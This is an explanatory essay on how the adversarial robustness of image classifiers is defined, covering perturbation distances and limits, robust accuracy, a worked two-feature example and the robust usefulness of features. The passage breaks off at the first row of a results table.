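# Defining the robustness of a classifier with and without human judgements of similarity

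## The question and the terms it needs

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers tune these numbers on labelled examples until the outputs match the labels. Researchers usually call a classifier robust if small changes to its input do not change its output. Interest in this property grew after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, altered images that accurate networks had classified correctly. A person could hardly see the changes, but the networks misclassified the altered images, and labelled every one in a set of different pictures "ostrich".

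Researchers have not settled what "small" or "robust" means here. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) summarised 380 papers in their survey *A.I. Robustness* and found robustness ill-defined across the literature. Some authors mean resistance to changes that an attacker has searched for, while others mean resistance to ordinary disturbances such as camera noise in poor light. In work on images, a small change has usually meant one too small to matter to a person. Robustness in that sense depends partly on what matters to people, and it is not obvious that it has to.

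### Inputs, perturbations and accuracy

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 784 pixels, and researchers commonly scale the brightness of each pixel to between 0 and 1. The true class of the input is its label, y. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function from an input to a number. The brightness of one pixel is a feature, and so is a score for how furry the animal in the picture looks.

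A perturbation, written δ, is a change added to an input, so that x becomes x + δ. Two ways of measuring its size recur throughout the field:

- ℓ2 distance is the straight-line length of the perturbation, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).
- ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single input value, max |δᵢ|.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. Changing every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 and an ℓ2 distance of √(784 × 0.01) = 2.8. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 in both, so it is the larger change in ℓ∞ but the smaller one in ℓ2. The perturbation limit, ε, is the largest perturbation that a definition of robustness allows, measured in a stated distance.

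An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately perturbed so that a classifier gets it wrong, even though its true class has not changed. Deliberate perturbations can cause far more errors than much larger random ones. Szegedy and colleagues computed perturbations of MNIST digits, typically about 0.06 per pixel, that made the targeted networks misclassify every digit. Random noise of typically 1 per pixel left the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right.

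Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a classifier f labels correctly, or P[f(x) = y]. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every allowed perturbation, or P[f(x + δ) = y for all δ of size at most ε]. Suppose a classifier labels nine of ten test images correctly, but an allowed perturbation can cause an error on four of those nine. Its standard accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 50%. Robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, because leaving the input unchanged is always allowed. It is also harder to measure, because a search for damaging perturbations may miss some. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports accuracies under its strongest attacks of more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The true robust accuracies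 could be lower than these figures but not higher.

### A definition without people in it

Ilyas and colleagues call the usual notion of robustness "human-specified" and contrast it with the geometry of the data. They argue that networks rely on features that predict the label well but change easily under perturbations people consider trivial, and that training for accuracy alone does not discourage this. They conclude that adversarial examples are fundamentally a human phenomenon, because these features count as fragile only under a notion of similarity that people chose.

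If people specified the usual notion of robustness, one could ask for a notion that people did not specify. Here, a definition of robustness is purely statistical if it uses only the classifier and the joint probability distribution of inputs and labels, which describes how often each input occurs with each label. Two researchers who share the classifier and the distribution, and have agreed on nothing else, should then compute the same number. Standard accuracy passes this test, but robust accuracy fails because the researchers would also have to agree on a distance measure and a limit. The framework of Ilyas and colleagues also fails because it takes the set of allowed perturbations as given.

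Whether reliance on human judgement is a defect in a definition of robustness depends on what the definition is for. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that malware has to keep its intended function, and that human perception may play no role in that. A measure of small changes based on human vision is of little use there. When critics said that distance-limited perturbations were too narrow a test, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed that these are a very small subset of the changes a model should withstand, but replied that they were studying "human-alignment". A researcher who wants to know whether a network relies on patterns that people cannot see needs a definition that refers to people.

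### Four places where human judgement enters

Human judgement can enter a definition of robustness through the distance, the limit, the labels and the way inputs are encoded as numbers.

The distance is the most familiar of these. ℓ2 and ℓ∞ are geometric distances, but researchers use them to approximate how similar two images look to people. Mądry and colleagues say that they choose the allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity, and they leave more comprehensive notions of it to later work. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) uses the common distances but acknowledges that none perfectly measures similarity as people perceive it. Calculating these distances requires no human judgement, but researchers choose which one to use, and the standard for that choice is human vision.

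Someone must also set the limit on the size of the changes. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give one reason for a limit that doesn't depend on human vision. An image stored with 8 bits per pixel discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to them. For MNIST, however, they allow changes of 0.25 per pixel, partly because people can still read the digits.

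Labels introduce human judgement in two ways. First, people supplied the labels in most image collections, so even a purely statistical definition inherits their opinions through the distribution. Second, robustness also needs a label for the perturbed image x + δ, which nobody has labelled. The usual assumption is that it keeps the original label. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training, which means training a classifier on inputs perturbed to maximise its error, as replacing the human labeller with a rule that "copies labels from nearby points". The distribution may be of little help in checking that rule, since such inputs are unlikely to occur naturally. Distance cannot replace a label either, because it is the same in both directions. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises the question of whether, when two neighbouring inputs receive different outputs, the original might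 equally be the adversarial example for its neighbour. Deciding which is adversarial requires a label for at least one of them.

A re-encoding is an invertible change in how inputs are written as numbers, such as storing the logarithm of each pixel's brightness instead of the brightness itself (leaving aside pixels that are exactly black). An engineer can always adapt the classifier to undo the change first, so that every image gets the same output as before and standard accuracy is unchanged, but the distances between images can change. Brightening one pixel from 0.01 to 0.02 and another from 0.50 to 0.51 are equal steps of 0.01 on the original scale, but on the logarithmic scale they measure about 0.69 and 0.02. Even a plain change of scale matters when people compare limits. Goodfellow and colleagues preprocessed CIFAR-10 in a way that altered the spread of its pixel values, so their limit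 of 0.1 on that collection is not equivalent to a limit of 0.1 on raw pixels between 0 and 1. A definition could therefore refer only to the classifier and the distribution and still give an answer that depends on how the inputs are encoded.

### Judging similarity and judging class

A judgement of similarity compares two inputs ("these two images look alike"), while a judgement of class concerns only one ("this is a frog"). Definitions of robustness tend to conflate the two because Szegedy and colleagues started from the assumption that a small perturbation cannot change the category of an image. That assumption allows a researcher to check the size of a change instead of asking a person what the new image shows. It is reasonable for most photographs and very small perturbations, but a person can judge two images to be similar and still assign them to different classes.

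Gilmer and colleagues distinguish perturbations that a person could not detect from perturbations that preserve the content. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match may crop the picture or re-film it from a television screen to get past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers notice the difference at once but do not mind, because it is still the same match. A small change can also alter the content, as when a few pixels of ink close the top of a handwritten 4 and turn it into a 9.

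*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) examines what happens when a distance and the true classes disagree. For a given input, ε* is the distance to the nearest point where the true class changes. A classifier that is robust only up to some limit below ε* can still misclassify inputs beyond that limit whose true class is unchanged. If it is robust beyond ε*, it must make the opposite mistake and give the old label to inputs whose true class has changed. If ε* varies between inputs, no single limit avoids both kinds of mistake.

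"Wrong" can also mean either different from the truth or different from what people say. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, insist on the first meaning, because if an adversarial example were defined as an input on which a classifier departs from human judgement, no adversarial example could ever fool a human. The two meanings are easy to separate for a task like deciding whether a number is prime, which has a right answer whatever people guess. They are much harder to separate for a perturbed photograph, so the researchers use the label that a person gave to the clean image. They then briefly showed 38 people images with perturbations that transferred well across computer vision models, and found that these influenced people's choices as well. Human judgements of class are therefore not a perfectly fixed standard, and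 depend partly on how long the person looks.

Comparisons between the robustness of people and machines call for caution. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) states that networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision, then narrows this to the claim that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. The narrower claim is better supported, because attackers can compute perturbations from the internal workings of a network but have no such access to a brain.

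Resistance to small perturbations also does not bring a classifier's judgements of class into line with people's. Reznik (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested 17 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. The models agreed with individual participants on 67.3% of images on average, while participants agreed with one another on 81.3%. The images were optimised to make other models disagree, so neither figure is a good guide to agreement on ordinary photographs. The gap between the figures is more informative, as is the disagreement among participants, which means that images like these have no single human label for a classifier to copy.

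### An example with two features

These issues are hard to tell apart in photographs, so it helps to have a problem small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of two numbers, feature A and feature B. The distribution supplies the labels here, so human judgement can enter only through the distance, the limit and the encoding.

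Feature A has mean 4y and standard deviation 4. Feature B has mean 0.2y and standard deviation 0.1. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared difference from the mean, measures how widely values scatter. Both features follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, and they are independent given the label, meaning that once y is known, knowing A does not help predict B.

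The rule "answer with the sign of A" has a standard accuracy of 84.1%. When y = +1, A is 4 on average, and the rule fails only if A falls below zero, which is 4/4 = 1 standard deviation below the mean. A Gaussian quantity stays above that point 84.1% of the time, and the case y = −1 is the mirror image. For the sign of B, zero lies 0.2/0.1 = 2 standard deviations from the mean, so the accuracy is 97.7%. B is a much better predictor than A, although its average values are twenty times smaller, because accuracy depends on the ratio of mean to standard deviation.

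A classifier can do better still by using both. For two Gaussian classes of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues give the most likely label as sign(xᵀΣ⁻¹μ), where μ holds the feature means for y = +1 and Σ describes their spread. With independent features this comes down to weighting each one by its mean divided by its squared standard deviation. The weights are 4/16 = 0.25 for A and 0.2/0.01 = 20 for B, so the classifier answers with the sign of

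S = 0.25A + 20B.

The mean of S is y(0.25 × 4 + 20 × 0.2) = 5y. Its variance is 0.25² × 16 + 20² × 0.01 = 1 + 4 = 5, so its standard deviation is √5. Zero now lies 5/√5 ≈ 2.24 standard deviations from the mean, which gives an accuracy of 98.7%. No other rule does better on this distribution. Adding the weaker feature to the stronger one cuts the error rate from 2.3% to 1.3%. Distributions with the same means and standard deviations but without the bell-curve shape would give different percentages.

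If someone records B in units a hundred times smaller, its mean becomes 20y and its standard deviation 10. The ratio is still 2, the best weight falls from 20 to 0.2, and all three accuracies stay the same. But two inputs that differed only in B, by 0.3, are now 30 apart.

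## A fixed limit on how far pixels may move

Researchers usually measure an image classifier's robustness either by finding the smallest perturbation that changes its output or by fixing a perturbation limit and measuring robust accuracy within it.

### The smallest perturbation and the fixed limit

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation. For an image x and a target label t that the classifier f does not give to x, they tried to find the δ that solves

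minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1,

where ‖δ‖₂ is the ℓ2 length of δ. Repeating this for every other label and keeping the shortest result gives the smallest perturbation that changes the output at all. Call its length r(x). It depends on the classifier, the input and the distance, but not on any limit or true label.

The shortest perturbation is hard to compute exactly for a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues used an approximate search, which can return a longer one. One of their MNIST networks, with a test error of 1.6%, misclassified every training digit after an average change of 0.058 per pixel, an ℓ2 distance of about 1.6. The same failure took an average change of 0.14 per pixel in a much simpler classifier, trained with a very heavy penalty on large weights, although that classifier got 20% of unmodified test digits wrong. By this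 measure, the less accurate classifier is more robust. In the extreme case, a program that labels every image "3" has an infinite r(x), because no perturbation changes its output, but it is right only about one time in ten.

Mądry and colleagues build accuracy into the definition. They choose a set of allowed perturbations, in their experiments all those of ℓ∞ size at most ε, and train the classifier to minimise

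E[ max L(x + δ, y) ].

The maximum is over the allowed perturbations, L is a loss (a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse), and E is the average over the distribution of inputs and labels. An attacker tries to reach the maximum, and the engineer adjusts the network to make it small. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average equals one minus the robust accuracy. The program that always answers "3" now has a robust accuracy of about 10%.

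The two measurements are closely related. A classifier is right at every point within ε of x exactly when it is right at x and r(x) is greater than ε. In the same distance, therefore,

robust accuracy = P[f(x) = y and r(x) > ε].

### Working out the smallest perturbation for a linear classifier

A linear classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where the xᵢ are the input values, the wᵢ are weights and b is a constant, and answers with the sign of the score. A perturbation that changes each xᵢ by δᵢ adds w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ to the score, and it reaches the point where the answer changes once this addition cancels the original score. The smallest perturbation that reaches this point is therefore the one that changes the score most for its size.

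In ℓ∞ distance, the attacker may move every input value by up to ε. The most damaging choice is to move each one by the full ε, in whichever direction pushes the score towards zero. This changes the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), and setting that equal to the size of the original score gives

r(x) = |score| / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

In ℓ2 distance, the most damaging perturbation points along the list of weights itself, and the same reasoning gives

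r(x) = |score| / √(w₁² + … + wₙ²).

Both formulas ignore the rule that pixels must stay between 0 and 1, which can only make the true value larger.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the ℓ∞ calculation to explain why tiny changes can have such a large effect. If n input values have weights of average size m, an attacker who moves each value by ε can change the score by εmn. The attacker can therefore change the score more when an image has more pixels, even though no single pixel moves any further. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the digits. When they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the most damaging direction, it misclassified 99%.

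The same method applies to the example with features A and B. The rule "answer with the sign of A" has a single weight of 1, so r(x) is the size of A. With a limit of 0.5, the rule is right under every allowed perturbation only if A has the correct sign and is more than 0.5 from zero. The mean of A is 4 on the correct side, which is 3.5 above the threshold, or 3.5/4 = 0.875 standard deviations. Robust accuracy is therefore 80.9%, compared with a standard accuracy of 84.1%. For the rule that uses the sign of B, the mean is 0.2, which is 0.3 below the threshold, or 0.3/0.1 = 3 standard deviations. Its robust accuracy is 0.1%, compared with a standard accuracy of 97.7%.

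The most accurate rule, the sign of S = 0.25A + 20B, does hardly better than B. An attacker can move S by 0.5 × (0.25 + 20) ≈ 10.1, while its mean is only 5, and accuracy falls from 98.7% to 1.1%. Other limits give different results:

| Perturbation limit (ℓ∞) | Sign of A | Sign of B | Sign of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| 0.05 | 83.8% | 93.3% | 96.3% |
| 0.1 | 83.5% | 84.1% | 90.8% |
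| 0.2 | 82.9% | 50.0% | 66.5% |
| 0.5 | 80.9% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

S has the highest robust accuracy for limits up to about 0.14, and A has the highest for larger limits. The distribution gives no reason to prefer a limit of 0.1 to one of 0.2, so whoever sets the limit also decides which rule is the most robust.

### Where the usual limits come from

If a classifier should ignore differences that are lost in 8-bit storage, the limit is 1/255 of the pixel range, and no human observer is needed to set it. Networks can fail even with changes this small. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave a photograph by moving each pixel value by the equivalent of the smallest step in 8-bit storage.

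The argument applies only to problems with "well-separated classes", because small differences across many pixels can add up. Suppose the task were to tell apart two almost identical levels of lighting. Averaging thousands of noisy pixels can reveal a difference of less than one brightness step, and a classifier would be right to respond to it. The argument therefore depends on the classes being well separated as well as on the precision with which pixels are stored.

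Goodfellow and colleagues based their limit of 0.25 for MNIST mainly on the data, not on human readers. Nearly every pixel in MNIST is either ink or no ink, so they expect a classifier to handle changes within a range 0.5 wide, or 0.25 in each direction. If every pixel were exactly 0 or 1, rounding would undo any change smaller than 0.5. The limit also has an upper bound that doesn't depend on human judgement. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, which would fool any classifier. Their own limit for MNIST is 0.3.

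Colour photographs contain many intermediate brightness values, so rounding would not restore them. For such images, these arguments support a limit of 1/255 and rule out anything above 0.5, but they don't settle the values in between, which include the usual limit for CIFAR-10, 8/255. Storage precision would justify that limit only if the images had five bits per colour value instead of eight, because five-bit storage discards differences smaller than 1/31, or about 8.2/255.

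Papers that use the 8/255 limit justify it only briefly. Mądry and colleagues adopt it for CIFAR-10 with no argument beyond their general aim of capturing perceptual similarity. *RobustBench* (2020), which introduced the public leaderboard, relies on limits "established in the literature" and adds that these are meant to be small enough for the true label to stay the same. That claim is about class, so testing it means checking whether people still see the original class at 8/255. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255, then repeats the comparison at 8/255 and finds the same overall trends. Such a check shows that a finding does not depend on the exact limit, but it gives no reason to prefer either value.

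Nobody defended the number at length, perhaps because the fixed limit began, according to Gilmer, Goodfellow and colleagues, as a toy problem. It was easy to evaluate, and researchers hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues report that the best solutions instead optimise the measure directly and seem not to carry over.

### Robustness curves

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, describe the limit and the distance as "two somewhat arbitrary choices". They propose to avoid choosing a limit by plotting a robustness curve, which shows, for every ε from zero up, the share of inputs with a misclassified point within ε. The curve's height at any ε is one minus the robust accuracy at that limit, so each column of the table above gives five points on a curve.

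A curve of accuracy against the perturbation limit can show whether a network's accuracy falls slowly or suddenly, which accuracy at a single limit cannot. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against perturbations of up to 0.3 and then attacked it at other limits. Its accuracy held up to the training limit and fell sharply soon after.

Curves can cross, however, as those for A and S do at about 0.14. Deciding which classifier is more robust then still requires choosing which values of ε matter. Averaging over all limits does not avoid this choice. The average distance from an input to the nearest error, counting existing errors as zero, is about 4.33 for A, 0.25 for S and 0.20 for B. A is far ahead only because the average weights every limit equally, including limits many times larger than the gap between B's two class means.

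This definition also requires choosing a distance. For a linear classifier the choice matters little, because the formulas for r(x) in different distances differ only by a constant factor, so changing the distance only stretches or compresses the curve. Göpfert and colleagues show that this no longer holds when the boundary between classes bends. In their example, a classifier with two inputs has a parabola as its boundary, and each point in a set lies at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from it. The ℓ2 curve jumps from zero to one at ε = 1, while the ℓ∞ curve for the same points climbs in steps, because their ℓ∞ distances to the boundary vary. With n inputs the two distances can differ by a factor of up to √n, which is √2 in this example and about 55 for the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

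For every classifier, robustness in ℓ∞ implies robustness in ℓ2 at the same numerical limit, because any perturbation with an ℓ2 distance of at most ε also has an ℓ∞ distance of at most ε. This guarantee is weak in practice, since an ℓ2 limit of 0.3 on an MNIST digit allows each pixel to change by only about 0.01 if the change is spread evenly over all the pixels.

Evidence about larger ℓ2 perturbations is mixed. Mądry and colleagues report that their MNIST network, trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations, stayed quite accurate up to an ℓ2 distance of 4.5, where they thought even people might struggle. Gilmer and colleagues cite later work in which small perturbations, measured by other distances, made the network misclassify images. The later result carries more weight because accuracy under one attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

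### Stable outputs and correct outputs

An output can be stable without being correct. With a limit of 0.5, the sign of A stays the same under every allowed perturbation for about 94% of inputs. It is stable but wrong for 13% of inputs, so the robust accuracy, which counts only inputs where the sign is both stable and correct, is 81%.

*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that there is no universally agreed definition of adversarial risk, the error rate under attack. Some of the differences are only apparent. An attacker who moves each input by at most ε can cause the same error rate as one who replaces the whole distribution with any other that is reachable by moving probability no further than ε. Other differences change the answer. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions by what they compare with f(x + δ), the label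 that the classifier gives to the perturbed input:

| The attack succeeds if f(x + δ) differs from | Name | Where the definition needs true labels |
|---|---|---|
| f(x), the classifier's own label for the original | Prediction change | Nowhere |
| the true label of x | Corrupted instance | At the original inputs |
| the true label of x + δ | Error region | At every allowed perturbed input |

The smallest perturbation used by Szegedy and colleagues belongs in the first row, and the fixed limit used by Mądry and colleagues belongs in the second. All three definitions agree if the classifier labels the original inputs correctly and no allowed perturbation changes the true label.

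Otherwise, the definitions can disagree widely. Diochnos and colleagues study classifiers of strings of random bits and measure distance by the number of bits an attacker flips. Suppose the true label is "yes" when five particular bits are all 1, but a classifier has learned to answer "yes" only if those five and fifteen others are all 1. It is right on 96.9% of strings. Changing its output takes ten flips on average, because about half of its twenty bits are 0. Causing an error takes only 2.5 flips on average, because setting the five relevant bits to 1 makes the true label "yes" while the classifier still answers "no". The classifier therefore looks about four times as robust under the prediction-change definition as under the error-region definition. The corrupted-instance definition gives a figure close to the prediction-change one. Diochnos and colleagues find that a classic learning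 algorithm often produces over-strict rules of this kind.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A perfect classifier makes no errors, so it is perfectly robust under the error-region definition. It can still score badly under the other two definitions, because it correctly changes its answer wherever the true class changes.

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) deals with this by adding a reference classifier. A perturbation counts as adversarial only if the reference gives x and x + δ the same label, and the classifier under test agrees with the reference at x but not at x + δ. For vision tasks, the paper uses the human visual system as the reference.

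In the two-feature example, the most likely label at any point is the sign of S, so that label can serve as the reference. Against this reference, the classifier that outputs the sign of S has no adversarial errors at any limit, because any perturbation that changes its answer also changes the reference label. Its robust accuracy at a limit of 0.5 was 1.1%. The two measures differ only in which label a perturbed input should have. Suggala and colleagues show that the requirement on the reference label is unnecessary if that label never changes within ε of any input that occurs. The two classes in the example overlap, so they violate this condition at every limit above zero.

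For photographs, the distribution can rarely supply the true label of x + δ, so a person has to give it or the researcher has to assume it. Borji's (2022) opinion piece, *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, drops distance from the definition. It covers any change that leaves the true label the same, including rotation and blur, and takes that label from an "oracle", meaning human experts or accurate physical measurement. Without distance, the definition depends more on whoever judges the class.

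### Limits set by an attacker's abilities

In computer security, the limit can come from what an attacker is able to do. Gilmer and colleagues examined the rules that more than fifty papers on defences set for attackers. Nearly all the papers let the attacker change a randomly chosen image only up to a fixed limit. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or system whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling case. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Borji also sees no point in assuming that changes must be imperceptible, because an attacker can wait until nobody is watching.

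Gilmer and colleagues propose describing the attacker's real constraints instead. These involve human judgement to different degrees:

- A person who gets past a face-recognition camera in disguise must not look suspicious to the guards.
- A spammer can compose a message from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to, but people must still be able to read the advertisement.
- Malware must still work, which a test on a computer can settle.
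- A thief who unlocks a stolen phone with a fake face may present anything at all, subject only to what can be physically made.

Similarity is irrelevant in the last two cases, and the two-feature example can be changed to match them. Suppose A and B are readings from two sensors, and an attacker has a device that can shift either reading by at most 0.5. The limit is now a measurable property of the device, so nobody has to judge whether two inputs look alike. If someone records B in units a hundred times smaller, the limit on B becomes 50 and every accuracy stays the same. The perturbed input keeps its original label because tampering with a reading does not change the thing being measured, so the corrupted-instance definition is the right one here.

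Two researchers using this kind of definition would have to agree on what the attacker can do, so it is not purely statistical. They may also need to agree on how often attacks happen. If attackers had such a device, the sign of A would make fewer errors than the sign of S only if they tampered with more than about 15% of inputs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for a real defence, which is worth using only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time.

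Changing the attacker can also reverse a ranking of classifiers. Gilmer and colleagues describe an attacker who submits unmodified images until the classifier makes a mistake. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained against perturbations on CIFAR-10 classifies 87.3% of unmodified images correctly, while the same design with ordinary training reaches 95.2%. This attacker would therefore need about 8 attempts on average to find an error in the first network and about 21 in the second. Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how much such errors matter. He argued that a test set does not reflect the conditions of use, and that it also matters how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error.

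When the attacker has to preserve what an image shows, a person has to judge whether the altered image still shows it. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues by altering only background pixels, well away from the ink. The digits stayed recognisable, but the network misclassified all of them. Drawing a single line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, with a median of six attempts before the first error. A larger ε would not solve the problem, because a limit wide enough to include the background changes would also include images of other digits.

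A test of robustness to such attacks needs a way to tell which changes preserve the content, and Gilmer and colleagues concede that "there is no obvious function" for this. Some of the best automatic measures of similarity rely on neural networks, whose own robustness is in question. As a short-term substitute, Gilmer and colleagues suggest testing classifiers on families of changes held back from training, such as added lines or altered backgrounds. Researchers would still have to decide which families preserve the content.

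## Features that still predict the label under attack

Robust accuracy describes a whole classifier, but Ilyas and colleagues apply the idea to single features to find out which patterns in the data a classifier relies on when a small perturbation fools it.

### Usefulness and robust usefulness

Their definitions cover problems with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. They first shift and scale each feature f so that it has mean zero and variance one over the whole distribution. The usefulness of f is then its correlation with the label,

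E[y f(x)].

A feature that always equals the label has a usefulness of 1, and one unrelated to the label has a usefulness of 0. If a feature f is negatively correlated with the label, −f is useful instead.

Robust usefulness is what remains of this correlation when an attacker perturbs each input to reduce it as far as possible:

E[ min y f(x + δ) ],

where the minimum is over the allowed perturbations. A feature is robustly useful if this number is above zero. A useful non-robust feature has a usefulness clearly above zero but a robust usefulness below zero, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

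A feature's usefulness depends only on the statistics of the data, but its robust usefulness also depends on which perturbations the researcher allows. Ilyas and colleagues limited perturbations to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

### A formula for linear features

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out robust usefulness for linear features, which have the form

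f(x) = (a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ) / s.

The aᵢ are weights, each input value has a mean of zero over both classes together, and s is the standard deviation of the weighted sum, also over both classes together.

Because f is linear, f(x + δ) = f(x) + f(δ), so a given perturbation adds the same amount to the feature whatever the input is. The attacker wants y f(δ) to be as low as possible. The lowest value within the limit is −ε‖a‖*/s, where ‖a‖*, the dual norm, is the largest change that a perturbation of size 1 can make to the weighted sum. It is the same for both labels, because the attacker can reverse the direction of δ. Therefore

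robust usefulness = usefulness − ε × ‖a‖* / s.

The dual norm is |a₁| + … + |aₙ| for an ℓ∞ limit and √(a₁² + … + aₙ²) for an ℓ2 limit, as in the formulas for a linear classifier's smallest perturbation.

In the two-feature example, A has a mean of 4y and a standard deviation of 4 within each class. Its standard deviation over both classes is √(16 + 16) ≈ 5.66, which gives a usefulness of 4/5.66 = 0.707. For B, the standard deviation over both classes is √(0.04 + 0.01) ≈ 0.224, and the usefulness is 0.2/0.224 = 0.894. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, the formula gives:

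| Feature | Usefulness | Loss under attack | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.707 | 0.088 | 0.619 |
| B | 0.894 | 2.236 | −1.342 |
| S = 0.25A + 20B | 0.913 | 1.849 | −0.936 |

The figure for B can be lower than −1, unlike a true correlation, because the attacker changes the feature while s still describes the unperturbed data.

For a single input value with mean μy, where μ is positive, the formula reduces to (μ − ε)/s. This is positive when μ exceeds the limit ε, however widely the values scatter. An input value with mean 0.6y and standard deviation 60 is therefore robustly useful at a limit of 0.5, although its sign matches the label only 50.4% of the time. B matches the label 97.7% of the time but is non-robust.

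The result also depends on how the inputs are encoded. If B is recorded in units a hundred times smaller but the limit stays at 0.5, B loses only 0.022 under attack and has a robust usefulness of 0.872, which is higher than A's. Ilyas and colleagues scale features so that their definitions do not depend on a feature's own units, but the limit applies to the inputs, whose units this scaling does not change.

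### Two other definitions of a robust feature

In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) define robust features without using the label. They call a feature robust if, with high probability, moving a randomly drawn input by at most ε cannot change the feature's value by more than a chosen threshold. A constant feature would satisfy this, so they also require the feature to vary substantially across the data.

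For a linear feature scaled to variance one, the largest change is ε‖a‖*/s, which is the loss in Goh's formula. When ε is 0.5, A can change by at most 0.088 and B by at most 2.236, so A is more robust under both definitions. The two definitions differ on features that are stable but uninformative. Suppose each input had a third number, with mean 0 in both classes and a standard deviation of 100. It could change by only 0.005, making it more stable than A, but it would not help predict the label. Garg and colleagues accept that their features are not guaranteed to contain information about the labels. They found that simple classifiers built on these features did well, but they tested only attacks transferred from other models and warn that stronger attacks might do more damage.

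The method of Garg and colleagues needs only a set of data points, a distance and a threshold. It links every pair of points closer than the threshold, then assigns each point a number so that linked points get similar numbers while the numbers as a whole still vary. If the data form two clusters too far apart for any allowed perturbation to bridge, every point in a cluster gets the same number, and no attacker can change that number. Garg and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, if this method does not produce a robust feature, none exists. Researchers can therefore ask whether a dataset supports robust features before training any classifier, but they still have to choose the distance.

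*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) classifies each input value separately as robust or non-robust. It calls a value with mean μ in one class and −μ in the other non-robust when |μ| is no larger than the attack limit ε, because an attacker can then shift both means to zero. When ε is 0.5, A is robust and B is non-robust, which matches the signs of their robust usefulness.

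Shifting B by 0.2 towards zero in each class makes its distributions in the two classes identical, because they were bell curves that differed only in their means. No classifier can then learn anything from B. If the distributions also differed in spread, a non-linear classifier could still use that difference to help predict the label after the means were made equal.

A shift of 0.2 is enough to make B uninformative, but the full shift of 0.5 does the most damage to a fixed classifier. The full shift moves B's mean from 0.2y to −0.3y, so B still separates the classes, but in reverse. Balcan and colleagues show that this can prevent adversarial training of a linear classifier from converging. If the engineer retrains the classifier fully on the perturbed data, it learns the reversed rule, the attacker then pushes B the other way, and the weight on B can keep changing sign. They model this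 contest as a game and find that it has an equilibrium in which the attacker only cancels the means of the non-robust inputs and the classifier gives those inputs no weight.

### Training only on the features of a robust network

A neural network's features are not linear, and nobody can list every function of an image. Ilyas and colleagues therefore looked for useful non-robust features indirectly, by altering the training images and testing what new networks learned from them. To make a "robust" version of CIFAR-10, they took these steps:

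1. They trained a network adversarially, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5.
2. For each training image x, they recorded the activations in the network's last layer before the output. These are the features that the network uses to choose a label.
3. They took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as x.
4. They gave the adjusted image the label of x.

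The random starting image has no connection with the label of x, so the features that predict the label in the new dataset should be mainly those that the robust network uses. As a control, they built a second dataset in the same way from an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on both datasets without any adversarial training and tested them on the original test images:

| Training method and data | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.5 |
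|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
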